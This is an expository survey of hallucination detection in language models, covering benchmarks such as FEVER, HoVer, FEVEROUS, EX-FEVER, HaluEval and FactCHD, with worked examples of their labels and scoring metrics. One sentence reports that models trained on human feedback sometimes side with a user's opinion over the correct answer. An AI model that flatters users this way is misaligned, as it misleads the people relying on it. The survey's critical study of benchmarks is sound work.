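# Detecting factual contradictions in language model outputs and justifying the verdict

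## What counts as a factual contradiction, and what a detector must return

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. This procedure does not check the text against the facts, so a model can produce a sentence that reads well but is wrong. For example, when a user asks about Thomas Edison's main contributions, a model may answer that he developed the first practical telephone, which was Alexander Graham Bell's work. Researchers call fluent text a hallucination if it is false or if the available evidence does not support it.

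Hallucination detection means judging an existing text, and a detector is any model or procedure that does this. It returns a verdict, such as "factual" or "non-factual". In more demanding versions of the task, it also returns a justification, which is an explanation or a set of evidence that a reader can check.

### Conflict with the world and conflict with a document

*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu et al., 2024) sorts hallucinations by what the text conflicts with. The Edison answer is a fact-conflicting hallucination because it conflicts with established facts. A faithfulness hallucination conflicts with material that the user supplied. In the survey's example, a passage places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, but the model's summary places it in the region's mountain ranges. A detector can catch the Nile error by comparing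 the summary with the passage, but it needs outside knowledge to catch the Edison error.

A sentence can pass one of these tests and fail the other. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) uses the example of a document that gives 2001 as the year Google was founded, when the correct year is 1998. If a model answers "1998", its answer is true but contradicts the document, while "2001" matches the document but is false. Someone who wants an accurate summary of the document needs "2001", and someone who wants to know about Google needs "1998". A benchmark's designers therefore have to decide whether to check answers against the document or against the facts before they can mark either one wrong.

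In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) reserve the word "hallucination" for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or input, and treat factual correctness as a separate problem. Suppose a model's training data end in September 2023 and a user asks in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics took place. The answer "Tokyo" is false, because Paris has since held the Games, but it is not a hallucination under this definition because it matches the training data. They argue that the truth about the world can be hard to determine and is sometimes controversial, whereas a model's training data and input are fixed.

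That is reasonable when the aim is to repair a model, but it helps less when the aim is to judge a text. Whoever runs the detector can rarely search the training data (*HalluLens* itself assumes that the data include Wikipedia), and the stale answer misleads the reader either way. The disagreement continues. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) treats hallucination and factuality as separate, while Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, build a detection benchmark on the older division into factuality and faithfulness.

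### Contradicted, or only unsupported

Evidence can support a statement, contradict it, or leave it undetermined (Belikova and Rykov, 2026, *Mycelium*). The third case is common. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, describe a news article that covers a London mayoral election without giving the year. One model's summary added "2016", which was correct but had no support in the article.

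A detector with only two labels, "supported" and "unsupported", must give that correct date the same label as a contradiction. This did little harm with the summarisation systems of 2020, because over 90% of the material they added from outside the article was wrong, as Maynez and colleagues found. Combining the two does more harm with recent models and open-ended text. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had gpt-5-mini write roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory. They split a random sample of these articles into claims (single statements that can be checked on their own) and had another model compare the claims with Wikipedia's article on the same subject. Where Wikipedia had such an article, it supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted 1.2% and left 30.5% undecided.

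With only two labels, nearly a third of those claims would count as failures, though almost none of these failures would be known contradictions. The precision score in *LLMpedia* leaves out the undecided claims, and 97.1% of the rest are correct. The same articles therefore score 68% or 97%, depending on whether undecided claims are counted as failures or left out.

The undecided claims are not necessarily true. Saeed and Razniewski interpret them as knowledge that the evidence doesn't cover, and point out that as subjects grew more obscure, the undecided share rose from 4% to 43% while the refuted share stayed at 2% or below. But a model that invented details about obscure people and places would produce much the same pattern, because Wikipedia seldom contains a sentence that refutes an invented detail.

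Detectors are bad at using the third label, "not enough information". *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) compared systems on several datasets of claims. On AVeriTeC, which collects claims from real fact-checks, the system with the best scores on refuted and supported claims reached 0.83 and 0.73 on those labels, but only 0.19 on "not enough information". The same system scored 0.18 on AVeriTeC's fourth label, which is for claims on which the evidence conflicts. "Refuted" verdicts are also unreliable. When a human annotator reviewed 99 of the Wikipedia verdicts in *LLMpedia*, 33 of each kind, the number of refuted claims fell from 33 to 24.

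Some detectors deliberately use only two labels. *MiniCheck* (2024), a family of small checking models, drops the "contradiction" class because contradictions are rare in its test data, and trains on "supported" against everything else. This is sensible for checking summaries, where an unsupported addition is a fault even if it is true. However, an "unsupported" verdict doesn't establish whether a statement conflicts with known facts.

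### The task in formal terms

The version of the task that asks for a verdict and a justification together has a compact statement, which Chen, Song and colleagues (2023), in *FactCHD*, set out for their benchmark of fact-conflicting hallucinations. The input is a question Q and a model's response R. The output is a pair

A = [l, e]

where l is a label, FACTUAL or NON-FACTUAL, and e is an explanation of why that label is right. Take the question whether the Alps or the Pyrenees are higher, and suppose the response names the Pyrenees. A good detector returns NON-FACTUAL, and adds that Mont Blanc in the Alps rises to about 4,800 metres while the highest Pyrenean peak, Aneto, reaches about 3,400. The benchmark holds a gold label and gold evidence for each item, meaning the verdict and the supporting facts that it treats as correct.

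The input doesn't mark which part of the response might be wrong, and it includes no document to check the response against. The detector must explain its verdict because guessing between two labels is right about half the time on a balanced test, and a reader can't tell a lucky guess from a sound judgement by the label alone.

Other benchmarks differ in where the false text comes from, which kinds of error their labels separate, and whether the detector judges a whole response, a single claim or a span (the exact stretch of words that is false). Qiu and colleagues also let the detector answer "Uncertain", which earns half a point, while a correct verdict earns one point and a wrong verdict earns none. "Uncertain" means that the detector is unsure, even though every item in their test has a definite gold label. "Not enough information", by contrast, is a judgement about the evidence and can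 itself be the correct verdict.

### What a detector can draw on

The easiest source to use is the knowledge that a model already stores in its weights, the numbers set during training, because this needs no search. A user gives the model the question and the response, then either asks for a judgement or reads the probability that the model assigns to the answer "true". But the detector may share the error that it is supposed to find. Huang and colleagues give the example of training data that repeatedly credit Edison with inventing the light bulb, when he improved on existing designs. A model trained on such pages repeats the claim, and a detector trained on the same pages would presumably miss the error.

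A detector can also put the same question to the model several times and measure how far the answers agree, on the theory that a model reproduces a fact it has learned but varies a detail it is making up. If the detector has access to the model's internals, it can instead use word probabilities or the network's activations. Belikova and Rykov caution that consistency is only an indirect proxy for factual support. As the light bulb example shows, a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

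A detector can also look things up. It searches Wikipedia or the web for relevant text and compares the response with what it finds. From that point on, checking a fact has become checking a statement against a document, the same operation that a summary needs. *MiniCheck* writes it as a function

M(D, c) ∈ {0, 1}

which takes a document D and a claim c and returns 1 if the document supports the claim. With several documents, the claim counts as supported if M returns 1 for at least one of them. Detectors that researchers built for summaries and document-based answers therefore matter for fact-conflicting hallucinations too, once a search step comes first.

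The conversion has two drawbacks, though. A single retrieved page that puts Google's founding in 2001 is enough to make "2001" a supported claim, and the number of comparisons grows quickly. *MiniCheck* cites biographies of 110 to 150 words that contain 26 to 41 separate facts each. Checking every fact in one biography against five documents takes 130 to 205 calls to M.

### Scoring the verdicts

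Suppose a detector judges 100 responses, of which 20 are false and 80 are true, with these results:

| | Response is false | Response is true |
|---|---|---|
| Detector returns "non-factual" | 15 | 10 |
| Detector returns "factual" | 5 | 70 |

Accuracy is the share of correct verdicts, here (15 + 70) / 100 = 0.85. This is only 0.05 higher than the score of a detector that always returns "factual", which would get 0.80 without catching a single error.

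Precision is the share of flagged responses that really are false: 15 of 25, or 0.60. Recall is the share of false responses that the detector flags: 15 of 20, or 0.75. A cautious detector tends to have high precision and low recall, and a suspicious one the reverse. F1 combines the two in their harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.67

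The F1 calculation leaves out the 70 responses that the detector correctly cleared. *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence* (2020) lists this omission among F1's weaknesses, along with its dependence on which class is the target. If the target is "factual" instead of "non-factual", the same detector's F1 rises to 0.90. Chen and colleagues use "non-factual", the natural choice when the aim is to catch errors. F1 also depends on the mix of true and false items. On a test set that is half false, a detector that flags everything has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and so an F1 of 0.67, the same as the detector in the table.

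Macro-F1 gives each class equal weight by computing F1 for every class and taking the plain average, here (0.67 + 0.90) / 2, or about 0.78. A detector that always answers "factual" gets only 0.44. A second formula, also called macro-F1, averages precision and recall over the classes first and then takes the harmonic mean. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019) shows that this second formula can give a heavily biased classifier too high a score. For a detector that flags just one of the 20 false responses and clears everything else, it gives 0.66, while the average of the class scores is 0.49.

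### The models that serve as detectors

Many detectors are language models, and most of those began as chat models. Developers first train a chat model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, which gives it most of its factual knowledge. They then train it to follow instructions and hold a conversation. One step is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on instructions paired with good responses. Another common step, reinforcement learning from human feedback, adjusts the model towards responses that people prefer. Those responses are not always true, and Huang and colleagues report evidence that models trained this way sometimes side with a user's opinion over the correct answer, which is a drawback in a model used to detect contradictions.

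Supervised fine-tuning can also train a chat model for a specific task. In detection tuning, each training example pairs a text to judge with the correct verdict, with or without an explanation. This teaches the model the task and the form of the answer, but it is doubtful that it can also supply missing facts. Huang and colleagues cite experiments in which models struggled to learn new facts during fine-tuning, and learning them was associated with more hallucination.

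Updating every weight of a large model is expensive, so researchers often use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced. It freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Where the model has a weight matrix W, the tuned model uses

W′ = W + γBA

in which γ is a fixed scaling factor and B and A are two thin matrices, the only parts that change in training. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With B 8 columns wide and A 8 rows high, the two together hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. On GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, the method cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of up to 10,000. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, provided that the developer gets a few settings right, and falls behind once the training data exceed what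 the added matrices can hold.

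## From checking human claims to recognising model errors, 2018 to mid-2023

Before chatbots came into wide use, researchers were already building systems that checked people's claims and returned a verdict with evidence. They were mainly short of claims with usable evidence. PolitiFact, a fact-checking website, had published thousands of verdicts, but its journalists justified them in ordinary prose, which a program could not easily use as gold evidence. For *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had annotators write claims and record the evidence for each one. Their dataset holds 185,445 claims, checked against Wikipedia.

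### FEVER and its evidence rule

Each annotator received a sentence from the introduction of a popular Wikipedia page and wrote short claims, each about a single fact. They also saw the opening sentences of the pages that the source sentence linked to, so that a claim could be more than a paraphrase. Annotators then altered the claims in six ways: rephrasing a claim, negating it, swapping a person, thing or relation for a similar one, swapping it for a dissimilar one, making the claim more specific, and making it more general. Some alterations made a true claim false, while others left it true or made it impossible to check.

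Annotators who did not know the source sentence then labelled each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". For the first two labels, they also recorded the sentences that justified the label. For example, "Fiji's largest island is Kauai" is refuted by a sentence that describes Kauai as the oldest Hawaiian island. Thorne and colleagues avoided the labels "true" and "false" because they did not regard Wikipedia as the only source worth checking.

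The line between "refuted" and "not enough information" depends on how much an annotator may infer. Wikipedia describes Shakira as a Colombian singer, but under the FEVER guidelines this did not refute the claim "Shakira is Canadian", because people can hold two citizenships. The correct label was "not enough information" unless a sentence explicitly ruled out her being Canadian. When five annotators labelled the same 7,506 claims, their agreement was 0.68 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

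Under FEVER's scoring rule, a "supported" or "refuted" verdict counts only if the system also returns a complete set of gold evidence sentences. One claim places the Rodney King riots in the most populous county in the USA, so a system has to return a sentence that puts the riots in Los Angeles County and another that gives the county's population rank. A "not enough information" verdict needs no evidence.

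Thorne and colleagues tested the rule on a simple three-step system. It retrieved the five Wikipedia pages whose wording was closest to the claim, picked five sentences from them, and passed these to a model trained to decide whether one text follows from another. The system labelled 50.91% of the test claims correctly, compared with about 33% for guessing. Under the evidence rule, its score fell to 31.87%.

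Most of the difficulty lay in finding the evidence. When given the gold sentences, the same verdict model labelled about 81% of the development claims correctly. Thorne and colleagues examined 961 failures by hand. The system had found no correct evidence in 58% of them, and it had found suitable evidence but chosen the wrong label in only 14%.

The rule can also mark a good answer wrong, because the gold evidence is incomplete. Expert annotators with no time limit searched for every sentence relevant to a sample of claims, and the ordinary annotators had recorded only 72% of the sentences the experts found. In 22% of the 961 failures, the system had retrieved evidence that the annotators had missed. The organisers of a later competition, described in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018), had annotators review such evidence and add it to the test set.

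### Guessing the label from the claim

A system can return the right evidence sentences and still base its label on the wording of the claim. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT, a language model often fine-tuned for classification, on FEVER claims without any evidence. It labelled 61.7% of them correctly, compared with 33.3% for always choosing one label. A leading system that read the evidence scored only about 8 points higher.

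To find the phrases responsible, they scored each phrase w against each label l by

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) × log( p(l | w) / p(l) )

where p(w, l) is the share of all phrase occurrences in the dataset that are this phrase under this label, p(l | w) is the share of the phrase's occurrences that carry the label, and p(l) is the label's overall share. The score is high for phrases that are both common and closely tied to one label. For "refuted", the top phrase was "did not": 83% of its occurrences in the training claims were in refuted claims, and 90% in the development claims. "Yet to", "refused to" and "failed to" were also near the top. These phrases came from the way annotators altered claims. Thorne and colleagues had noticed during trials that most annotators struggled to negate a claim except by adding "not", and had redesigned the interface to discourage it.

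A more favourable explanation is that BERT had learned some of the facts from Wikipedia during training. Recognising a false claim from memory is what a detector without documents is supposed to do. Schuster and colleagues tested this explanation with an older type of classifier whose only outside knowledge came from its word representations. It reached 57.3% with ordinary representations and 54.1% with random ones. Knowledge carried by the representations therefore added about 3 points, and without it the classifier was still some 21 points above the baseline. The test doesn't measure BERT's own knowledge, but it shows that wording alone was enough to produce most of the effect.

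They then built a test set in which a claim's wording alone cannot reveal the verdict. For example, the claim "Tim Roth is an English actor" came with a supporting sentence, and they wrote a second pair in which both the claim and the evidence call him American. Matching each claim with the other's evidence gives two more pairs, both refuted, so each claim appears once as supported and once as refuted. On these pairs, where guessing gives 50% accuracy, the leading system fell from 81.8% to 58.7%, and a BERT model that read the evidence fell from 86.2% to 58.3%.

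Giving more weight in training to claims that broke the pattern, such as supported claims containing "did not", raised BERT's accuracy on the new pairs only slightly, to 61.6%. It also lowered accuracy on the original FEVER claims to 84.6%.

*Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports much the same result for another model, RoBERTa, which reached 61.50% on FEVER from the claims alone and 88.93% with evidence. Evidence helped, but a good FEVER score did not establish that a system had compared the claim with its evidence.

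### Longer claims, tables and written explanations

More than 87% of FEVER's claims need information from only one Wikipedia article. Jiang, Bordia and colleagues (2020) built *HoVer*, a dataset of about 26,000 claims that each need two to four articles. They increased the number of articles needed by replacing names with descriptions. For instance, they replaced "Patrick Carpentier" with the Rookie of the Year in the 1997 season of CART, a motor-racing series, so a system has to identify the driver before it can check what he drove. A model that saw only the claims reached 63.7% accuracy on two labels, and one that also had all the gold evidence reached 81.2%. When the system had to find the evidence itself, it returned the right label and at least one relevant sentence from every necessary article for only about 15% of claims, compared with 81% for people.

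HoVer has no separate label for contradictions because its annotators could not reliably distinguish "refuted" from "not enough information". The dataset combines the two as "not supported". For example, one claim says that Christian Bale starred in a 2010 film by an American director, and the evidence mentions a film by an English one. An annotator could choose "refuted", or could choose "not enough information" because Bale could have made another film that year. In a check of 100 claims, a further annotator matched the majority label 63% of the time with three labels, and 90% once those two were combined.

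Aly, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *FEVEROUS*, added tables. Their 87,026 claims draw on sentences, table cells or both, from anywhere in a Wikipedia article. They extended the evidence rule to all three labels:

Score = 1 if ŷ = y and E ⊆ Ê for at least one gold evidence set E, and 0 otherwise

Here y is the gold label, ŷ is the predicted label and Ê is the evidence that the system returns. Extra evidence carries no penalty, since the annotators had probably missed some, but a system may return at most 5 sentences and 25 cells. The first system scored 0.18. Aly and colleagues also checked for wording that gave away the label as the annotators worked, and a claim-only model reached 0.58 accuracy, against 0.56 for always choosing the most common label. They also changed the rule for contradictions, so that annotators marked a claim as refuted if, given the evidence, they would feel misled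 by the claim. Under this rule "Shakira is Canadian" is refuted, so the same claim and sentence have different gold labels in FEVER and FEVEROUS.

In all three datasets, the justification is a set of extracts. *EX-FEVER*, first posted in October 2023, added human-written explanations for more than 60,000 claims that require two or three articles to check. For a refuted claim, the explanation also identifies the part that is wrong. For example, if a claim says Queen's album *A Night at the Opera* was released on 21 December 1975, the explanation gives the correct date, 21 November, and states that the album was not released on 21 December.

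A classifier trained on these gold explanations chose the right label 99.29% of the time, which *EX-FEVER* takes as a sign of their quality. But the form of the explanations may partly account for this accuracy, since those for refuted claims tend to contain a correction, and many for undecidable claims begin by stating that there is no information. To score new explanations, *EX-FEVER* used ROUGE, which counts the words that two texts share, and acknowledges that this penalises correct explanations worded differently from the gold ones.

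### HaluEval: false answers written by a model

People wrote FEVER's false claims as short edits, and a chatbot's errors may not resemble them. *HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, May 2023) tests detection on text written by a model. It contains 30,000 generated samples and 5,000 ChatGPT responses with human labels.

Li and colleagues built the generated samples from 10,000 questions with known answers, 10,000 dialogues and 10,000 news articles with summaries, all taken from existing datasets. They had ChatGPT produce a false counterpart for each correct text in two steps, which they call sampling and filtering.

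In the sampling step, ChatGPT received the question, the right answer and the relevant facts, with instructions to write a plausible but wrong answer. One of the examples in the prompt was the question of which U.S. highway gives access to Zilpo Road and is also known as the Midland Trail, with U.S. Highway 60 as the right answer and U.S. Highway 70 as the false one. ChatGPT wrote two false answers to each question, one from a single complete prompt and one after receiving the instructions piece by piece in a conversation.

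In the filtering step, ChatGPT chose between the two false answers. The prompt asked it to pick the correct answer, and the prompt's examples paired a right answer with a wrong one, such as Highway 60 with Highway 70. In the real items, however, both options were false, so ChatGPT picked the one that looked more like the truth. This makes the test hard, especially for ChatGPT, which had selected those answers itself.

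The prompt described four ways for ChatGPT to make an answer wrong. About half of the false answers (5,102) were supposed to be too general or too specific. Another 2,280 were based on a misunderstanding of the question, and 1,240 on a bad inference from the facts. Only 1,378 followed the pattern of the highway example, a direct factual contradiction. An answer that is too general may be unhelpful without being false, so HaluEval's question-answering part tests for more than fact-conflicting hallucination.

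For the human-labelled part, Li and colleagues began with 52,000 instructions from Alpaca, a dataset for training chat models. They had ChatGPT answer each one three times and kept the 5,000 instructions whose answers differed most, reasoning that a model varies the details it makes up. Three people labelled each response and marked any false spans, with disagreements settled by majority vote. In one response, ChatGPT named an 1840 daguerreotype called "Cat with Blue Ribbon" as a candidate for the oldest photograph of a cat, which no known facts support. Agreement between labellers was high, with a kappa of 0.81. The final version of the paper reports hallucinations in 977 responses, or 19.5%. Because the selection favoured instructions on which ChatGPT was inconsistent, this figure does not measure its error rate in ordinary use.

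### How well ChatGPT recognised the errors

In HaluEval's main test, a model is given one answer, either the right one or its false counterpart, and must judge whether it contains a hallucination. The model may reply only "Yes" or "No", so the test covers its verdict but not its justification. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy. For question answering, the prompt supplies no document, so the model has to rely on what it learned in training.

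ChatGPT, then running on gpt-3.5-turbo, reached 62.59% on question answering. An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, came close with 60.05%, while its successor text-davinci-003 and the original GPT-3 were both slightly below 50%. These models are now several generations old, and their scores are a record of 2023. Li and colleagues also tried three ways of helping ChatGPT, with these accuracies in per cent:

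| | Question answering | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 62.59 | 72.40 | 58.53 |
| With relevant facts from Wikipedia | 76.83 | 73.80 | not tested |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 59.58 | 71.39 | 61.21 |
| With the true text beside the false one | 49.19 | 68.67 | 49.46 |

Supplying facts helped most, raising ChatGPT's accuracy on question answering by 14 points, though it still misjudged nearly a quarter of the answers. The gain was much smaller in dialogue and also small on *EX-FEVER*, where ChatGPT labelled 45.78% of claims correctly from memory and 47.91% with the gold documents. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised this to 58.69%, so the model needed to be shown how to use the evidence as well as given it.

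Reasoning steps lowered the score on question answering by 3 points. Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning cannot supply a missing fact and may disturb the final judgement. Reasoning did help with summaries, where the model can work through the source document in the prompt. Qiu and colleagues found that reasoning before the verdict brings a partial improvement with the models of 2026.

ChatGPT's accuracy fell to chance when it saw both answers, which is odd because it had more information than when it saw one and could still have judged each separately. Li and colleagues think the two answers were too similar for it to tell apart. But later work found surface differences between the true and false answers. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that HaluEval's false responses tend to be longer, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, separated true from false almost perfectly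 by comparing their wording.

How often ChatGPT fails on summaries depends partly on how hallucination is defined. Of the 3,868 failures that Li and colleagues sorted by type, 3,106 involved summaries with details that were true but absent from the article. HaluEval counts such summaries as hallucinated, just as Maynez and colleagues counted the correct "2016" in the mayoral election summary as a hallucination.

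### The human-labelled responses and a missing baseline

On the 5,000 human-labelled responses, the main results table in the final version of *HaluEval* gives ChatGPT an accuracy of 79.44%. This looks much better than its 62.59% on question answering, but the classes here are far from balanced. With 977 hallucinated responses, 4,023 have none, so a detector that always answers "no hallucination" is right on

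4,023 / 5,000 = 80.46%

of them. ChatGPT did slightly worse than this without the excuse of never trying. An accuracy of 79.44% means 3,972 correct verdicts, which is 51 fewer than the constant answer gets. Each hallucination that ChatGPT caught added one correct verdict to that total and each false alarm removed one, so it must have raised 51 more false alarms than it caught hallucinations. Whatever its recall was, its precision was below one half.

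The table of improvement strategies in the same paper gives a different figure for ChatGPT on this part, 86.22%, and 86.50% with reasoning steps. These would put ChatGPT about 6 points above the 80.46% scored by always answering "no hallucination". They are probably left over from an earlier version of the paper, which counted 616 hallucinated responses instead of 977 and gave 86.22% in both tables. With 616, always answering "no hallucination" scores 87.68%, which again beats ChatGPT and also beats the other three models in that version.

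## FactCHD: testing verdicts and explanations together, October 2023

HaluEval tests only the verdict, and only a minority of its false answers are direct factual contradictions. FactCHD covers only fact-conflicting hallucinations and requires a detector to explain its verdict as well. Many of its items require the detector to combine several facts. *Unveiling the Siren's Song* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the benchmark in October 2023, and a revised version appeared at the IJCAI conference in 2024.

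### Four patterns of factual error

Chen and colleagues sort the pairs of question and response into four patterns, according to what a detector has to do with the facts.

In the vanilla pattern, one fact determines the verdict. In Chen and colleagues' example, the question is whether Tata Motors belongs to the BSE SENSEX, an Indian share index. The response is that the company is excluded, and the gold verdict is NON-FACTUAL because the company is in the index.

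The multi-hop pattern requires a chain of facts. To check the founding date of the university Yao Ming's wife attended, a detector needs to know that Yao married Ye Li, that she studied at Shanghai University of Sport, and that the university was founded in November 1952. The false response names the right university but gives the founding date as March 1954.

Comparison items require comparing facts, for example to decide whether the basketball player Chris Paul, at 183 centimetres, is taller than Franklin Delano Roosevelt, at 189. The false response gives both heights correctly but names Paul as the taller man, so a detector could catch the error without knowing either height beforehand.

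Set-operation items are about things that meet several conditions at once, such as English-language films that Tom Cruise produced and Hans Zimmer scored. The correct response is *Mission: Impossible II* and *The Last Samurai*, and the false one is *Top Gun* and *Jerry Maguire*.

| Pattern | Training samples | Test samples |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 31,986 | 4,451 |
| Multi-hop | 8,209 | 1,013 |
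| Comparison | 5,691 | 706 |
| Set operation | 5,497 | 790 |
| Total | 51,383 | 6,960 |

Vanilla items make up 64% of the test, so the average scores mostly reflect the checking of single facts.

### How ChatGPT and human reviewers produced the items

For the three patterns that combine facts, Chen and colleagues started from two knowledge graphs, the general Wikidata and the medical PrimeKG, which store facts as links between things, such as "Yao Ming, spouse, Ye Li". They chose 438 common types of link and followed them for several steps from randomly selected entries, collecting small groups of connected facts. From each group, ChatGPT wrote a question that needed all of the facts to answer, along with a correct response and a plausible false one. Its instructions for making a response false were nearly the same as HaluEval's.

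Chen and colleagues drew the vanilla items from FEVER and four similar datasets on climate, health, COVID-19 and science, keeping only the supported and refuted claims. In their published prompt for this step, the claim serves as the response, and ChatGPT writes only a question to precede it. For instance, the claim that the screenwriter Chris Terrio is American became the answer to a question about his country. So most of FactCHD's responses probably began as claims in fact-checking datasets, although it is meant to test the detection of errors in model output. FEVER's refuted claims often contain giveaway phrases such as "did not", which may also appear in FactCHD.

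The 2023 version also describes having ChatGPT judge these claims first and using its answers to help decide which ones to keep. The wording doesn't make clear whether this selection favoured claims that ChatGPT got right or wrong. If it favoured claims that ChatGPT got wrong, ChatGPT's later score on vanilla items understates its ability on such claims in general.

To make the generated text realistic, Chen and colleagues had also put hand-written questions to three open models, ChatGLM, Alpaca and Vicuna, and labelled the answers by hand. They compared samples of ChatGPT's output with these answers and revised the prompts, aiming for at least 95% of samples to match in style before generating the full dataset.

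ChatGPT also wrote the gold explanations, which Chen and colleagues call evidence chains, using the question, the response, the correct label and the underlying facts. In one example, the question is how many children the head of government had in the country where the distributor of the film *The Killer Inside Me* is located. The response is that John F. Kennedy had two. The explanation identifies the distributor as Warner Bros., the country as the United States and the head of government as Kennedy, then corrects the number of children to four.

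Chen and colleagues then filtered the data twice. They first used Sentence-BERT, a model that measures how similar two texts are in meaning, to find near-duplicates, and removed 1,542 training samples and 832 test samples. Then 21 annotators, working in groups of three and allowed to use search engines, checked whether each item fitted its pattern, whether the response was true or false as labelled, and whether the explanation was logical. Their votes removed another 565 training samples and 258 test samples, about 1% and 4% of what they had reviewed. Agreement between annotators on the remaining test samples had a Fleiss's kappa of 0.858. This is hard to compare with FEVER's 0.68, because FEVER's annotators chose among three labels themselves, while FactCHD's reviewed finished items and the kappa leaves out those they rejected.

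### Gold labels that depend on the sampled facts

Agreement does not guarantee that a label is factually correct. In one of the four worked examples in the detectors' prompt, the response names Zambia as the country with the highest fertility rate in 1999. The gold label is FACTUAL because Zambia's rate of 6.116 children per woman is the highest "among all the countries listed" in the evidence, but Niger's rate was higher that year. A detector that took Niger's rate into account would return NON-FACTUAL, and the benchmark would mark that answer wrong.

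Two more of the four examples concern the standard language code for the English that a person speaks or a production uses. Both responses are "en-GB", the code for British English. According to the gold explanation, this is wrong because English has a part called Australian English, whose code is "en-AU". But English also has a British variety, and the explanation includes no reason to prefer the Australian one. The random walk presumably reached the Australian entry. The Kennedy question has a similar defect, since the United States has had dozens of heads of government.

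A detector doesn't see the sampled facts, so it can't know which country list or which variety of English the label assumes. Three of the four examples that Chen and colleagues selected for detectors to learn from have this problem, though they do not show how common it is in the whole test set.

### What FactCls measures

FactCHD scores the verdict and the explanation separately. Chen and colleagues define the verdict score, FactCls, as "Micro F1" with NON-FACTUAL as the positive class, which is ambiguous. Micro-F1 usually means adding up the correct and incorrect verdicts over all classes before computing F1. When every item gets exactly one label, this equals accuracy, because each wrong verdict counts as a false positive for one class and a false negative for the other. But naming a positive class suggests the ordinary F1 for the NON-FACTUAL class.

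FactCls is almost certainly the F1 for false responses, not accuracy. If it were accuracy, the average over the whole test would equal the average of the four pattern scores, weighted by the number of samples. For Llama2-7B-chat, a chat model from Meta with 7 billion weights, the weighted average is 5.58, but the reported average is 5.77. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, the figures are 51.90 and 52.82. These gaps are too large to be caused by rounding. The explanation score, which is a plain average over items, does match, with both figures at 29.41 for Llama2-7B-chat. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which later used the benchmark, also describes its metric as micro F1 "for positive samples".

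This changes how one should read the 5.77. It does not mean that Llama2-7B-chat was wrong 94% of the time. Suppose a test has 100 false and 100 true responses, and a detector flags 3 of the false ones and 1 of the true ones. Its precision is 3/4 and its recall 3/100, so

F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.03 / (0.75 + 0.03) = 0.0577

The model's accuracy is (3 + 99) / 200, or 51%. It was probably about as accurate as random guessing and almost never returned NON-FACTUAL. Chen and colleagues also attribute its low score to errors it missed.

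F1 has no fixed chance level. On a balanced test, a detector that flags a random share q of all items has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of q, which gives

F1 = 2q / (1 + 2q)

Flagging 3% of items at random gives a score of about 5.7, flagging half gives 50, and flagging everything gives 66.7. The 2023 version of the paper described GPT-3.5-turbo's score of 52.82 as just above chance, but the published version leaves this out. Flagging 56% of items at random would give the same score. Assuming the test really is balanced, only a score above 66.7 proves that a detector did better than guessing.

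Chen and colleagues state that the benchmark is balanced, but they don't report how many items are factual and non-factual, overall or by pattern. The exact split matters because if about 60% of the test responses were false, a detector that flagged everything would score 74.7, the same as the best tuned model without outside evidence.

Quite different detectors could reach an F1 of 74.73 on a balanced test. One could catch every false response but wrongly flag 68% of the true ones, for an accuracy of 66%. Another could catch only 60% of the false responses but raise no false alarms, for an accuracy of 80%. The score thus shows real ability to tell true responses from false ones, but not how many true responses a user would see flagged. The paper doesn't report precision or recall, which would have shown this.

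### Scoring explanations by shared words

ExpMatch compares a detector's explanation with the gold one. The gold explanations follow a template. They open by repeating the response and calling it correct or incorrect, then give the facts, and close with a stock sentence about whether the item contains faulty reasoning. Chen and colleagues call the factual part the body and the rest the head and tail, and weight them as follows:

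ExpMatch = 0.7 × body score + 0.3 × head-and-tail score

The body score is an F1 over single words, regardless of order. The head-and-tail score is ROUGE-L, which uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. An explanation without a verdict scores 0. Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusions with body weights of 0.75 and 0.8 as with 0.7.

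The Tata Motors item can serve as a worked example. Leaving out an introductory phrase, the gold body is "Tata Motors is actually a constituent of the BSE SENSEX index", which has 11 words. Suppose a detector writes "The BSE SENSEX includes Tata Motors". This has 6 words, 5 of which also occur in the gold body, so

Body score = 2 × 5 / (6 + 11) = 0.588

The gold head and tail have 21 words in total. Suppose the detector copies the 14-word head exactly and closes with "So the answer is wrong", for a total of 19 words. The longest common sequence has 15 words: the 14 of the head, and "is" from the closing sentence. The F-score version of ROUGE-L is then 2 × 15 / (19 + 21) = 0.75, and

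ExpMatch = 0.7 × 0.588 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.637

or 63.7 on the benchmark's scale. Now suppose the detector copies the gold body but inserts "not" before "a constituent". The body score rises to 2 × 11 / (12 + 11) = 0.957 and ExpMatch to 89.5, although the explanation is now false and contradicts its own opening. Word overlap can't distinguish a correction from its denial. Nor does it register who did what to whom: an explanation that Kennedy had "2 children, not 4" contains exactly the same words as one that he had "4 children, not 2".

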